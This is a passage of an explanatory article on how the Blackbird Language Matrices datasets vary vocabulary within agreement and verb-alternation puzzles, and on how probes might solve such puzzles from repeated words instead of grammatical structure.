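# Lexical variation in probing datasets: testing whether language models learn structure or reuse words

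## Why can the reuse of words be mistaken for knowledge of structure?

In a dataset that tests grammar, lexical variation is how much the words differ between the sentences of one test item while the grammatical structure stays the same. Researchers control it because a language model can pass the test without having learned the grammar, if the same words recur so often in an item that the model can find the answer by matching them. To tell whether a model has learned the grammar or is matching words, some datasets present the same structural puzzle with minimal, partial and maximal lexical variation. The best-developed family of these datasets, the Blackbird Language Matrices (BLM), began in Geneva in 2022.

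There is now abundant evidence that language models handle grammar. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. They checked 147 studies that looked for syntactic information inside a model, and 85 per cent reported finding it. But they consider it still unclear when models rely on superficial statistical patterns instead.

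### Language models, sentence embeddings and probes

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting what comes next. After *the children went outside to*, a good model gives *play* a high probability. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the words that actually follow and adjusts these numbers slightly to reduce the error. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (Linzen and Baroni, 2020) illustrates this with the vectors (1, 2.5, 3) for *table*, (1.2, 2.5, 2.8) for *desk* and (2.1, −3, 4) for *dog*. In a transformer, each layer recomputes a token's vector from the tokens around it, so *programs* gets a somewhat different vector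 in each sentence.

A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole sentence. A common way to compute it is to average the token vectors, so a sentence with n tokens and vectors h₁ to hₙ has the embedding (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n. Merlo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built their embeddings this way in *Blackbird Language Matrices*, and each one has 768 numbers however long the sentence is.

None of the 768 numbers is labelled "plural subject" or anything similar. To find out whether the embeddings contain that information, researchers train a probe, a small separate system that predicts a given property from the embeddings. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an original model f that turns a sentence x into a representation f(x), and a probe g that maps f(x) to a property z, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. Researchers run sentences with known z through f, which they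 leave unchanged, and adjust g until its predictions fit these training sentences. They then test g on new sentences. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, used 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences for each of ten such properties, and reported accuracy, the percentage of correct predictions.

The probe in a BLM study has a harder task. It receives the embeddings of seven sentences that follow a pattern and produces a vector for the eighth. Its choice is the candidate answer whose embedding best matches that vector, and it is trained to make the right answer match better than the wrong ones. BLM studies report F1, which combines precision (the share of chosen answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers that the system chose). If a system picks exactly one candidate per puzzle and each puzzle has exactly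 one right answer, precision and recall are equal, and F1 is the proportion of puzzles solved. With six candidates, blind guessing would score about 0.17.

A probe's score means little on its own. Belinkov asks, for example, whether a score of 87.8 is high or low. It helps to compare the score with what a classifier can achieve from the words alone, which may be lower or higher. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) reports that the best English probe reached 97.3 per cent on a classification task, against 83.6 for the better of two classifiers that used only word frequencies. In Arabic, word frequencies gave the better result, 97.4 per cent against the probe's 85.7. A reader who saw only the 85.7 might well have taken it for evidence of grammatical analysis.

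### Agreement follows structure, not nearness

A structural task is one whose correct answer depends on how the parts of a sentence relate, not on which words fill them. Subject-verb agreement is the standard example. An English verb in the present tense takes a singular or a plural form to match its subject, as in:

*The computer with the programs is broken.*

The verb is singular because *computer* is the head of the subject. *Programs* is plural and nearer to the verb, but it belongs to a phrase inside the subject and does not determine the verb's number. Linguists call such a noun an attractor because people and language models sometimes make the verb agree with it. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, reserve the term for intervening nouns that differ in number from the subject. The BLM studies use it for any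 noun between subject and verb.

A rule that the verb agrees with the nearest noun would produce *are* in the sentence above. Agreement with the first noun works better there, but it fails in other sentences. In *The farmer that the parents love swims*, *love* agrees with *parents* and *swims* agrees with *farmer*, so each rule gets only one verb right. Getting both right in general requires grouping the words into phrases and clauses.

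Rules of thumb succeed surprisingly often. Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and tested it on about 1.2 million sentences from Wikipedia. The network erred in 0.83 per cent of them, and a version given only the common nouns erred in 4.2 per cent. On ordinary sentences, then, a network with hardly any access to structure looks almost as good as one with much more. The difference was large only when the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject. In those cases the full network erred 6.5 per cent of the time with singular subjects and 5.4 per cent with plural ones, while the nouns-only version erred 46.4 per cent of the time.

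This suspicion persists with newer models. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that models still handle agreement poorly in some complex sentences but not others, which may suggest that they rely on specific patterns or surface heuristics instead of a general rule.

### The repeated-word confound

A confound is a factor that varies together with the one under study, so that either could explain the result. In the Wikipedia sentences, nearness is a confound because the nearest noun is usually the subject. Attractors control for nearness but not for the repetition of words, which is another confound.

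*BLM-AgrF* (An, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first BLM dataset on agreement, which is in French, and Merlo and colleagues give an English counterpart. One English puzzle opens with *The computer with the program is broken*, and its seventh sentence is *The computer with the programs of the experiment is broken*. In between, the subject and the first attractor switch between singular and plural in a regular pattern, and the second attractor appears from the fifth sentence on. The right completion is *The computers with the programs of the experiment are broken*. Every sentence in the puzzle and every candidate answer takes its content words from *computer*, *program*, *experiment* and *broken*.

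A system that has learned agreement and worked out the rhythm will choose the right completion. So might a system that has learned something much narrower, for example that *computers* goes with *are* and that certain forms of *program* turn up at certain places in the sequence. A surface word cue is a recurring word or word form, like these, that points to the right answer without any analysis of structure. Such cues stay stable from one sentence to the next because the surrounding words never change. A high score on the puzzle therefore gives no reason by itself to think that the system has learned structure rather than word cues.

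A probe can rely on words instead of structure because sentence embeddings preserve information about which words a sentence contains. Conneau and colleagues trained a probe to identify from a sentence's embedding which of 1,000 words the sentence contained. It did well even when the embedding was just an average of fixed word vectors, which ignores word order. Probes using the same average were also very good at telling whether the subject was singular or plural. Conneau and colleagues explain that in 75.9 per cent of the test sentences, the subject's number was also the majority number among the nouns. A probe can therefore often get the subject's number right without identifying the subject.

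The probe itself may also memorise words. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) describes how a probe can identify a word from its vector and memorise the label that went with that word in training. The probe's score then looks like evidence of a grammatical abstraction in the model, even though the probe only needed vectors that distinguish one word from another. Researchers have devised controls for this, including tasks with random labels that a probe can solve only by memorising.

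### Variation within an item, overlap with training, and vocabulary size

"Varied vocabulary" can mean at least three different things about a dataset, and they are easy to run together.

Within-item variation is how much the words differ between the sentences of one test item. If *The computer with the program is broken* is followed by the same sentence in the plural, there is almost none. If *The keys to the cabinet are missing* comes next instead, the structure is the same apart from number, but every content word is new. The three BLM levels differ in this property, and *Tracking linguistic information in transformer-based sentence embeddings through targeted sparsification* (2024) describes them as different amounts of lexical variation "within an instance".

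Train-test overlap is the extent to which words in the test items also occur in the training items. In an example from *HyperLex* (2016), a dataset about which things are kinds of other things, the training pairs include *dog–animal*, *cow–animal* and *cat–animal*, all marked as correct. A system may learn only that *animal* is a good second word, and would then accept *table–animal* as well. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) calls this shortcut "lexical memorization" and blocks it with a lexical split, in which the training and test sets share no words. The split excludes every pair that has one word in the training vocabulary and the other in the test vocabulary.

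A full lexical split is barely practical for whole sentences. Any two sets of sentences share articles, prepositions and common verbs, and test words that never occur in training tend to be rare, so they don't represent the language well. Conneau and colleagues instead separated only the target words, so that no verb whose tense the probe had to identify occurred in both training and test. Even so, a classifier given only the words in each sentence, without their order, scored 77.7 per cent on tense, where guessing gives 50. The split prevented it from memorising the target verbs, but it could still use the other verbs in the sentence, which usually have the same tense as the main one.

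Vocabulary size is the number of different words in the whole dataset, so it can be large even when the words within each item barely vary. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a test of English grammar, draws on more than 3,000 vocabulary items, while some earlier generated datasets had fewer than 200. Yet each BLiMP item is a pair of sentences, such as *The cats annoy Tim* and *The cats annoys Tim*, that differ in at most one vocabulary item. This repetition is a deliberate control. The test compares the probabilities a model assigns to the two sentences, and rare words or extra length would lower a sentence's probability for reasons unrelated to grammar. In a puzzle, however, repeated words are a confound when a newly trained probe can exploit them.

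Vocabulary size, train-test overlap and variation within each puzzle can change independently, as a made-up dataset shows. It has a hundred puzzles, each with its own nouns and verbs, with eighty for training and twenty for testing. The vocabulary is large, and the training and test sets share no content words, but the words never vary within a puzzle. Swapping sentences of matching structure among the training puzzles, and separately among the test puzzles, would raise the variation within each puzzle from minimal to maximal without changing the vocabulary or the overlap. An and colleagues made their most varied French puzzles by this sort of recombination. Giving the test puzzles the nouns of the training puzzles would instead raise the overlap without changing the variation within each puzzle.

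### Comparing scores across levels of variation

Researchers use such datasets to compare a system's scores as the words vary and the structure stays fixed. If the system does as well when every sentence has its own words as when all the sentences share the same few, repetition cannot explain its success. If its score falls as the words become more varied, repetition probably explained part of its earlier success. An and colleagues drew this second conclusion about French agreement, attributing the success on their least varied puzzles to "superficial clues".

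Changing the words is not a complete test of structure, because it removes cues that depend on words but leaves cues that depend on position. In the main-clause puzzles about the computer, the subject always comes first, so the rule "agree with the first noun" gives the right verb whatever the nouns are. A lower score is also ambiguous, since the embeddings may contain the structure and a small probe may need more examples to find it among varied words. As Belinkov stresses, a probe can detect information that the language model never uses in its own predictions, so a high score does not establish what the model itself does.

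Dependence on particular words may also be compatible with abstraction. Models handle agreement better with frequent words, and Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, describe two interpretations of this finding. Some researchers infer that models lack abstract rules. Others think that learners, human or artificial, arrive at abstractions through experience with particular nouns and verbs. Studdiford and Misra's own models performed above chance with invented nouns but worse than with real ones, which partly supports both interpretations.

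Later experiments cast some doubt on the basic inference. Merlo and colleagues found that, for agreement, training on the least varied puzzles often gave the best results, even when the test puzzles were more varied. That should not happen if repeated words taught a system only to match words.

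## How are datasets with minimal, partial and maximal lexical variation built?

If only the words changed from one level of lexical variation to the next, any difference in scores would be due to the words. How close the BLM datasets come to this depends on how the researchers made the puzzles.

### A Raven's matrix made of sentences

The puzzles are modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from 1938. Each item is a grid of pictures with the last one missing. The pictures change according to unstated rules, and the test-taker has to choose the picture that continues the pattern. In an example from Merlo and colleagues, every picture contains a red dot and a blue square. From left to right the dot moves one place clockwise, and from top to bottom the square moves one place anticlockwise. Only one of the answer choices has both shapes in the right place.

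Merlo, An and Rodriguez (2022), in *Blackbird's language matrices (BLMs)*, applied the idea to language with a dataset of 44,800 sentences. Phrases replace the shapes, and grammatical properties such as singular and plural replace colour and position. People who solve Raven's matrices identify the objects and their attributes, then look for the rules that connect them. A BLM puzzle requires the same two steps. For instance, a solver identifies the subject of each sentence and whether it is singular or plural, then notices that the number switches from one sentence to the next.

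Merlo, Samo and colleagues, in *Building structured synthetic datasets*, define the task formally. Each puzzle has a linguistic phenomenon LP, a context C, an answer set W and one correct answer w_c, and the task is to find w_c in W given C. The phenomenon has external rules, which show in the words (the verb matches the subject in number), and internal rules, which do not (the distance between subject and verb is irrelevant). Further operations arrange the sentences in a sequence. Alternation switches a property back and forth, and progression adds something, such as another noun. To produce more puzzles, the researchers vary the words by using a larger pool of sentences, but keep the shape of the puzzle and these operations constant.

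### The agreement template and its wrong answers

A template is the abstract structure of a puzzle before words go in. The one for agreement, filled with English words, looks like this:

| | Subject | First attractor | Second attractor | Verb | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | singular | singular | none | singular | The computer with the program is broken. |
| 2 | plural | singular | none | plural | The computers with the program are broken. |
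| 3 | singular | plural | none | singular | The computer with the programs is broken. |
| 4 | plural | plural | none | plural | The computers with the programs are broken. |
| 5 | singular | singular | singular | singular | The computer with the program of the experiment is broken. |
| 6 | plural | singular | singular | plural | The computers with the program of the experiment are broken. |
| 7 | singular | plural | singular | singular | The computer with the programs of the experiment is broken. |
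| 8 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ??? |

The subject and verb switch between singular and plural with every sentence, and the first attractor switches every two sentences. The second attractor appears in the fifth sentence and stays singular. The eighth sentence must therefore have a plural subject, first attractor and verb, and a singular second attractor.

In the most recent version of the template, there are eight candidates to choose from, and each wrong one belongs to a fixed class:

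| Class | Candidate | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The computers with the programs of the experiment are broken. | Nothing |
| Coordination | The computers with the programs and the experiment are broken. | *And* replaces *of*, so the structure is different |
| Wrong number of attractors | The computers with the programs are broken. | The second attractor is missing |
| Wrong first attractor | The computers with the program of the experiment are broken. | *Program* should be plural |
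| Wrong second attractor | The computers with the programs of the experiments are broken. | *Experiments* should be singular |
| Agreement error on the verb | The computers with the programs of the experiments is broken. | The verb matches none of the nouns |
| Agreement error on the first attractor | The computers with the program of the experiments is broken. | The verb matches *program* |
| Agreement error on the second attractor | The computers with the programs of the experiment is broken. | The verb matches *experiment* |

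Four of the seven wrong answers are grammatical, so a system that has learned only the agreement rule can eliminate just the last three candidates and must guess among the other five. Learning only the noun pattern leaves two candidates, the correct answer and the last one in the table. Solving the puzzle reliably requires both the rule and the pattern, and the type of wrong answer chosen gives some indication of which is missing.

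Each of the 2023 French puzzles had only six candidate answers, with a single class of agreement error. In An and colleagues' printed example, three of the five wrong answers have a singular subject where the pattern requires a plural one. A system could rule out all three by checking the first noun. In the newer set above, every candidate has a plural subject, so this shortcut no longer works.

### From 32 seeds to 2,304 French puzzles

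An and colleagues took French phrases from psycholinguistic experiments on the agreement errors that French and English speakers make, which Julie Franck, Gabriella Vigliocco and Janet Nicol published in 2002. One example is *l'ordinateur avec le programme de l'expérience* (the computer with the program of the experiment). An and colleagues added verb phrases by hand, and to this one they added *est en panne* (is out of order). They also lengthened some of the subjects, then wrote out the singular and plural forms of each part. This gave them 32 seeds, each a hand-made set of phrases from which many puzzles can be assembled.

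Each seed yields puzzles in three types of clause. The main clause is the plain sentence, as in the table above. In the completive clause, that sentence is embedded in a longer one, as in *Jean suppose que l'ordinateur avec le programme est en panne* (Jean supposes that the computer with the program is out of order). The relative clause adds more words between the subject and verb, here *dont Jean se servait* (that Jean was using) after *programme*.

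An and colleagues varied the order of the sequences so that a system could not simply memorize it. A sequence may begin with a plural subject instead of a singular one, the sentences with two attractors may come first, and the second attractor may be plural. They count 24 sequences for each seed and clause type. Their printed formula, a product of binomial coefficients, would give only 3, but it gives 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 if the order of the choices matters. The whole set then has 32 × 24 × 3 = 2,304 puzzles. This set is type I, the level of minimal lexical variation, where the context and the candidates all use the same few words.

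An and colleagues used 90 per cent of the puzzles for training and the rest for testing. Each seed supplies 72 puzzles, so a random split would put about seven puzzles from each seed in the test set. Nearly all the words in the test puzzles would then also appear in the training puzzles. The same may be true at the other two levels.

### Replacing words and mixing sentences

For type II (partial variation), An and colleagues blanked out one word at a time and used CamemBERT, a French language model trained to fill in missing words, to find the five most probable fillers. For the subject of *Les ordinateurs avec le programme de l'expérience sont en panne*, these were *serveurs* (servers), *appareils* (devices), *ordinateurs* (computers, the original word), *connexions* (connections) and *logiciels* (pieces of software).

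In main clauses, An and colleagues blanked out the subject and the noun after it. In the other two clause types, they also blanked out the subject and verb of the added clause, such as *Jean* and *suppose*. This gives ten positions across the three clause types, each with five fillers. Each clause type has 768 type I puzzles (32 seeds × 24 sequences), so there should be 768 × 10 × 5 = 38,400 type II puzzles, which matches the number they report.

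The same total would result if one filler replaced a word in all the sentences of a puzzle at once. But such a puzzle would have *serveur* wherever the original had *ordinateur*, and would be no more varied inside than before. The definitions point to a different result. An and colleagues describe type II as having one different word in each sentence. The page for the current data, Idiap's *BLM-AgrF (Blackbird Language Matrices Subject-Verb agreement in French)*, likewise speaks of a one-word difference across the sentences of a puzzle. (Idiap is the Swiss research institute that distributes the data.)

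Type III, the level of maximal variation, needs no new words. An and colleagues kept the sequence of structures but filled it with sentences from different type II puzzles. For example, a sentence with a singular subject and a plural attractor is replaced by another sentence of the same form. This produced another 38,400 puzzles, whose sentences share few words or none. Some overlap is hard to avoid with only 32 seeds. If the seven context sentences and the right answer each came from a randomly chosen seed, about 61 per cent of the puzzles would have at least two sentences from the same seed.

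The next table shows one puzzle at all three levels. The type I sentences come from Merlo and colleagues, and the other two columns contain invented examples that follow the definitions.

| | Type I (minimal) | Type II (partial) | Type III (maximal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer with the program is broken. | The computer with the program is broken. | The vase with the flower is cracked. |
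| 2 | The computers with the program are broken. | The servers with the program are broken. | The letters from the lawyer are late. |
| 3 | The computer with the programs is broken. | The device with the programs is broken. | The road to the villages is closed. |
| 4 | The computers with the programs are broken. | The terminals with the programs are broken. | The drawings by the children are lovely. |
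| 5 | The computer with the program of the experiment is broken. | The laptop with the program of the experiment is broken. | The window in the kitchen of the hotel is open. |
| 6 | The computers with the program of the experiment are broken. | The machines with the program of the experiment are broken. | The guards at the gate of the palace are asleep. |
| 7 | The computer with the programs of the experiment is broken. | The tablet with the programs of the experiment is broken. | The book about the birds of the island is expensive. |
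| Answer | The computers with the programs of the experiment are broken. | The phones with the programs of the experiment are broken. | The doors to the rooms of the museum are locked. |

Function words such as *the*, *of*, *is* and *are* recur even in the last column, because a puzzle about agreement is hard to build without them. The variation is mostly in the content words.

The candidate answers change along with the context. In type I, the right answer and the one with the wrong second attractor differ by a single letter, the *s* of *experiments*. In type III, the wrong answer might be *The portraits of the wives of the kings are famous*, so a system must recognise a difference in number between two sentences that also differ in most of their words. Type III is therefore harder because both the pattern and the error are less obvious.

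Since 2023, Idiap has released version 2.0 of the French data, with a new answer set and new type II and type III puzzles. It provides 2,048 training and 256 test puzzles for type I, and 5,000 training and 4,060 test puzzles for each of types II and III. In January 2026 Idiap regenerated the data because the templates of some type III examples did not match their sentences. The researchers choose type III sentences by their structure, so a mislabelled sentence can break the pattern that the system is supposed to find.

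For English, Italian and Romanian, native or near-native speakers wrote seeds based on the French ones. A multilingual model then proposed seven fillers for each blank, and the researchers checked and edited the lists by hand. The English set, Idiap's *BLM-AgrE (Blackbird Language Matrices Subject-Verb agreement in English)* (2024), is close to the French one in size, with 2,282 type I puzzles, but is not an exact translation.

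### "Partial" means different things in different datasets

Other BLM datasets cover verb alternations, which are regular pairings of two sentence patterns for one verb. For example, one can spray the wall with paint or spray paint onto the wall, and *load* allows the same two patterns. These datasets use the same labels, but a label does not always indicate the same amount of variation.

| Dataset | Minimal | Partial | Maximal |
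|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Same content words throughout | One word differs in each sentence | Few or no shared content words |
| Spray/load | Same verb and same nouns | Same verb, different nouns | Different verbs and nouns |
| *Roll* verbs | One verb | Two verbs | Listed, but construction not described |

Merlo and colleagues built the spray/load data from 30 verbs and took an example of each from a collection of real texts, mostly Amazon reviews. For every verb they selected five agents (who does the spraying), five themes (what is sprayed) and five locations. In type I, for example, a girl sprays paint onto a wall in every sentence. In type II the verb is still *spray*, but the agent, theme and location may all change from sentence to sentence. A type II spray/load puzzle may therefore repeat little more than the verb, whereas a type II agreement puzzle still repeats most of its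 words.

Merlo and colleagues give an Italian type II puzzle, about who eats what, that falls between minimal and maximal lexical variation. The verb is always *mangiare* (to eat). The people and the food vary, but *una bistecca* (a steak) appears in four of the seven context sentences.

For verbs such as *roll* and *spin*, the types differ in how many verbs a context uses. Type I uses one verb throughout, and type II uses two. The overview of the datasets lists three levels for these verbs, but the description of how the datasets were built covers only types I and II.

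A fall in score from type I to type II therefore cannot be compared directly between agreement and spray/load, because the step is much larger in one than in the other. The two ends of the scale are easier to compare, and some versions of the data keep only those. *Blackbird Language Matrices Tasks for Generalization* (Merlo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) offered types I and III for French agreement and English spray/load. Idiap's *BLM-AgrI-Gen (Blackbird Language Matrices Subject-Verb agreement in Italian)* has only types II and III, with just ten training puzzles for each.

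*Datasets for Verb Alternations across Languages* (Samo and Merlo, 2026) drops the middle level and renames the other two. In MinLex (minimal lexical variation), the whole puzzle uses the same words. The paper's simplified example has three context sentences: *The artist broke the vase two years ago*, *The artist broke the vase* and *The vase broke two years ago*. The answer is *The vase broke*. In MaxLex, the sentences keep this structure but differ from one another in their words. The context becomes *The queen chipped the scepter this morning*, *The artist broke the vase* and *The door opened at midnight*, and the answer is *The situation improved*.

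Not every language allows both levels. Hebrew builds its verbs by fitting a root, usually of three consonants, into one of several patterns, and many roots do not occur in all the patterns. It is often impossible to build a puzzle that uses the same root in four patterns, so Samo and Merlo made their Hebrew data in MaxLex only.

### How sensible are the generated sentences?

A model that fills blanks may produce sentences that no one would say. The BLM researchers checked their seeds and the proposed words by hand, and Merlo and colleagues also report ratings for the *roll* verbs. For these verbs, they used 64 hand-made sentence pairs as seeds and generated further material with RoBERTa, which fills blanks as CamemBERT does, and GPT-4, which they prompted with pieces of program code.

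The raters were authors of the study with training in linguistics who had not created the data. They worked through ten questionnaires of 192 sentences each and gave every sentence two scores from 1 to 5, one for grammar and one for whether it made sense. The averages for two raters were:

| Source and sentence pattern | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with an object | 4.74 and 4.75 | 4.54 and 4.47 |
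| GPT-4, without an object | 4.37 and 4.68 | 4.11 and 4.12 |
| RoBERTa, with an object | 4.68 and 4.61 | 4.39 and 4.19 |
| RoBERTa, without an object | 4.30 and 4.44 | 3.98 and 3.55 |

The grammar is good throughout, but the sentences make sense less reliably, especially RoBERTa's sentences without an object, where the second rater's scores also varied widely (a standard deviation of 1.75 on a five-point scale). Both raters gave *The numbers rolled into a pillow* the highest mark for grammar and the lowest for meaning. *The golfer swung the driver* and *The baby wound around the ankle* each got a 5 for meaning from one rater and a 1 from the other. For the golfer sentence, this may be because only one rater read *driver* as a golf club.

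The finished puzzles also contain some odd sentences. One context sentence in the printed *roll* example ends with *was into a pillow*. In a type III spray/load puzzle, the correct answer is *The tomatoes splatter water all over the grill*, which requires the reader to accept tomatoes as the agent.

Strange sentences are not necessarily a fault in a test of grammar. A reader can identify the subject of *The numbers rolled into a pillow* even though the event is implausible. In the alternation puzzles, however, meaning is part of the task, because a system has to tell who acts from what is acted on. If it is unclear whether a baby can wind around an ankle, the right answer is also less clear.

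### Does more than the words change?

If type II sentences were less plausible than type I sentences, or contained rarer words, a lower score on type II could have nothing to do with repetition. Language models do handle agreement better with frequent words, as Studdiford and Misra discuss.

As a partial safeguard, Merlo and colleagues' formal definition limits replacements to a model's ten most probable candidates and requires the new sentence to be about as probable as the old one. A sentence's probability reflects both how common its words are and how well they fit together, so this limits how much either can change. Both can still change, though, because a rarer word that fits the context better can leave the sentence's probability unchanged. The ratings don't rule out such differences between puzzle types, because the raters judged individual *roll* sentences, not puzzles of different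 types. Merlo and colleagues also report no comparison of word frequency between the types.

CamemBERT's replacements for *ordinateurs* seem to vary in how well they fit the sentence. Servers with a program can be out of order, but connections with a program make less sense. Replacing a noun in French may also mean changing its article. All five nouns take *les* in the plural, but the singular forms include *l'ordinateur*, *le serveur* and *la connexion*.

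These worries apply mainly to the step from type I to type II. In the 2023 French data, type III recombines sentences from type II. If it draws on them evenly, average sentence plausibility and word frequency are the same in both types. Any difference in scores between these two types must then come from how the sentences are combined.

Even so, mixing changes more than which words appear. A type I puzzle stays on one topic, the broken computer, while a type III puzzle moves between topics. Prepositions may also differ, since each seed has its own. Tenses and auxiliary verbs differ too in Samo and Merlo's Italian MaxLex example, where some artists painted landscapes, logos will be drawn, and wheat must be sown. A sentence embedding combines all of this, so a probe trained on type III has to find the singular-plural pattern among differences in topic, preposition and sometimes tense.

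## How could a system solve a puzzle from repeated words alone?

In a type I puzzle, a system can reach the right answer by adding and subtracting words. The worked example below illustrates how that could happen, but it is not a finding about what trained networks do.

### Adding and subtracting sentences

Treat each sentence as a bag of words, a count of how often each word occurs that ignores their order. *Computer* and *computers* are then two different words with nothing in common, and so are *is* and *are*. In the puzzle about the broken computer, the last three context sentences are:

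- Sentence 5: The computer with the program of the experiment is broken.
- Sentence 6: The computers with the program of the experiment are broken.
- Sentence 7: The computer with the programs of the experiment is broken.

Now add the counts for sentences 6 and 7 and subtract those for sentence 5:

| Word | Sentence 6 | Sentence 7 | Sentence 5 | 6 + 7 − 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
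| computer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| computers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| program | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| programs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| is | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| are | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| with, of, experiment, broken | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

The last column contains exactly the words of the correct answer, *The computers with the programs of the experiment are broken*. Sentence 6 is sentence 5 with *computers* and *are* swapped in, and sentence 7 is sentence 5 with *programs* swapped in. The sum combines both swaps and requires no notion of a subject or a verb.

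Sentence 4 plus sentence 5 minus sentence 1 gives the same words, so more than one such sum works. Varying the sequence, as An and colleagues do, doesn't prevent all of them. Sentence 6 plus sentence 7 minus sentence 5 still works, because in every version the last four sentences cover the four combinations of singular and plural for the subject and first attractor.

If each word had one fixed vector, the sum would also work on averaged embeddings, because all four sentences have ten words. In a transformer it works only approximately, because the vector for *program* changes slightly with the words around it.

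With maximal lexical variation, the sum breaks down. The invented type III puzzle in the previous section has these sentences in the same places:

- Sentence 5: The window in the kitchen of the hotel is open.
- Sentence 6: The guards at the gate of the palace are asleep.
- Sentence 7: The book about the birds of the island is expensive.

Here 6 + 7 − 5 gives a count of three for *the* and one each for *of* and *are*. It also gives a count of one each for *guards, at, gate, palace, asleep, book, about, birds, island* and *expensive*, and minus one each for *window, in, kitchen, hotel* and *open*. The sum includes every *the*, *of* and *are* in the correct answer, *The doors to the rooms of the museum are locked*, but none of its other five words.

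Varying only some of the words disrupts this method less. In the type II version of the computer puzzle, where only the subject noun changes from sentence to sentence, the sum yields every word of the answer except *phones*. If the first attractor changed instead, the sum would miss that noun and the cue that it should be plural.

### Choosing the closest candidate

A BLM system only has to produce a vector, e_pred, that matches the right candidate better than the others, not the answer's exact words. An and colleagues score each match by the cosine of the angle between e_pred and the candidate's embedding, while Merlo and colleagues use the dot product, which is computed by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on their directions and never exceeds 1.

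With word counts as vectors and 6 + 7 − 5 as the output, the eight candidates of the computer puzzle score as follows:

| Candidate | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16 | 1.00 |
| Coordination | 15 | 0.94 |
| Wrong number of attractors | 11 | 0.92 |
| Wrong first attractor | 15 | 0.94 |
| Wrong second attractor | 15 | 0.94 |
| Agreement error on the verb | 14 | 0.88 |
| Agreement error on the first attractor | 13 | 0.81 |
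| Agreement error on the second attractor | 15 | 0.94 |

The correct answer scores highest on both dot product and cosine, but in the type III puzzle it can lose. The wrong candidate *The portraits of the wives of the kings are famous* has a dot product of 12 and a cosine of 0.55, compared with 11 and 0.54 for the correct answer. It scores higher only because it contains *of* twice.

Training adjusts the system to reduce a quantity called the max-margin loss:

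L = Σᵢ max(0, 1 − score(e_c, e_pred) + score(eᵢ, e_pred))

Here e_c is the embedding of the correct answer, and the sum runs over the embeddings eᵢ of the wrong ones. A wrong answer adds nothing to the loss if the correct answer scores at least 1 higher. Otherwise it adds the shortfall. With the dot products in the table, the correct answer scores at least 1 higher than every wrong one, so the loss is zero. If a network learned this word arithmetic, training on such puzzles would not push it to learn anything else.

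The cosine version is harder to satisfy. A lead of 0.06 still leaves a loss of 0.94, and if two candidates have a cosine similarity of 0.96 to each other, no output vector can favour one over the other by more than √(2 − 2 × 0.96), or about 0.28. The loss therefore stays above zero, and training continues to adjust the system to widen the gap even when it already chooses correctly. In both versions, a lead that comes from matching words reduces the loss as much as an equal lead that comes from structure.

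### How varied words can hide structure

The same sum also works on structure. Suppose an embedding records whether the subject and each attractor are singular or plural, regardless of the nouns used. Then 6 + 7 − 5 gives a plural subject, a plural first attractor and a singular second attractor, which is the right pattern in both type I and type III. A simple model shows that a system with this information may still choose wrongly in type III.

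Let each candidate's embedding be the sum of a structure part and a word part. Its score is then also a sum, with one contribution from each. When the correct answer is compared with a wrong one, its lead is

D + n_c − nᵢ

where D is the structural margin, the lead it would have if only the structure parts counted. The terms n_c and nᵢ are what the word parts add to the scores of the correct and wrong candidates.

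In type I, the candidates use the same few words, so n_c and nᵢ are almost equal and nearly cancel. (The candidate with a missing attractor is an exception, since it lacks *experiment*.) In type III, every candidate has its own words, and some will match the output better than others by accident, as *of* did above. Treat these accidents as independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s for each candidate. The difference between two of them has standard deviation s√2, so the chance that the correct answer loses one comparison is

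Φ(−D / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Two cases with the same structural margin show how much the noise matters. The last row assumes seven wrong candidates, all with the same margin.

| | Little word noise | Much word noise |
|---|---|---|
| Structural margin D | 1 | 1 |
| Word noise s | 0.25 | 1 |
| Chance of losing one comparison | 0.2% | 24% |
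| Chance of solving the puzzle | 98.6% | 38.5% |

The embeddings encode the structure equally well in both columns, but the system solves fewer than two in five puzzles in the second column. Random guessing would solve one in eight. The score can therefore fall from type I to type III even if the system never relied on matching words, because the varied words make the structure harder to detect.

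A hybrid puzzle could help distinguish such a fall from one caused by the loss of repeated words. It would have a type III context, but its candidates would all be built from one set of words. A system could not solve it by matching content words, because the candidates' content words would not appear in the context. Word noise would nearly cancel out, as in type I. A system that relied on structure should recover most of its score.

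The noise depends on the probe as well as the embeddings, so s shrinks if the probe learns to produce output vectors that respond to structure and ignore differences between words.

### What averages and cosines capture

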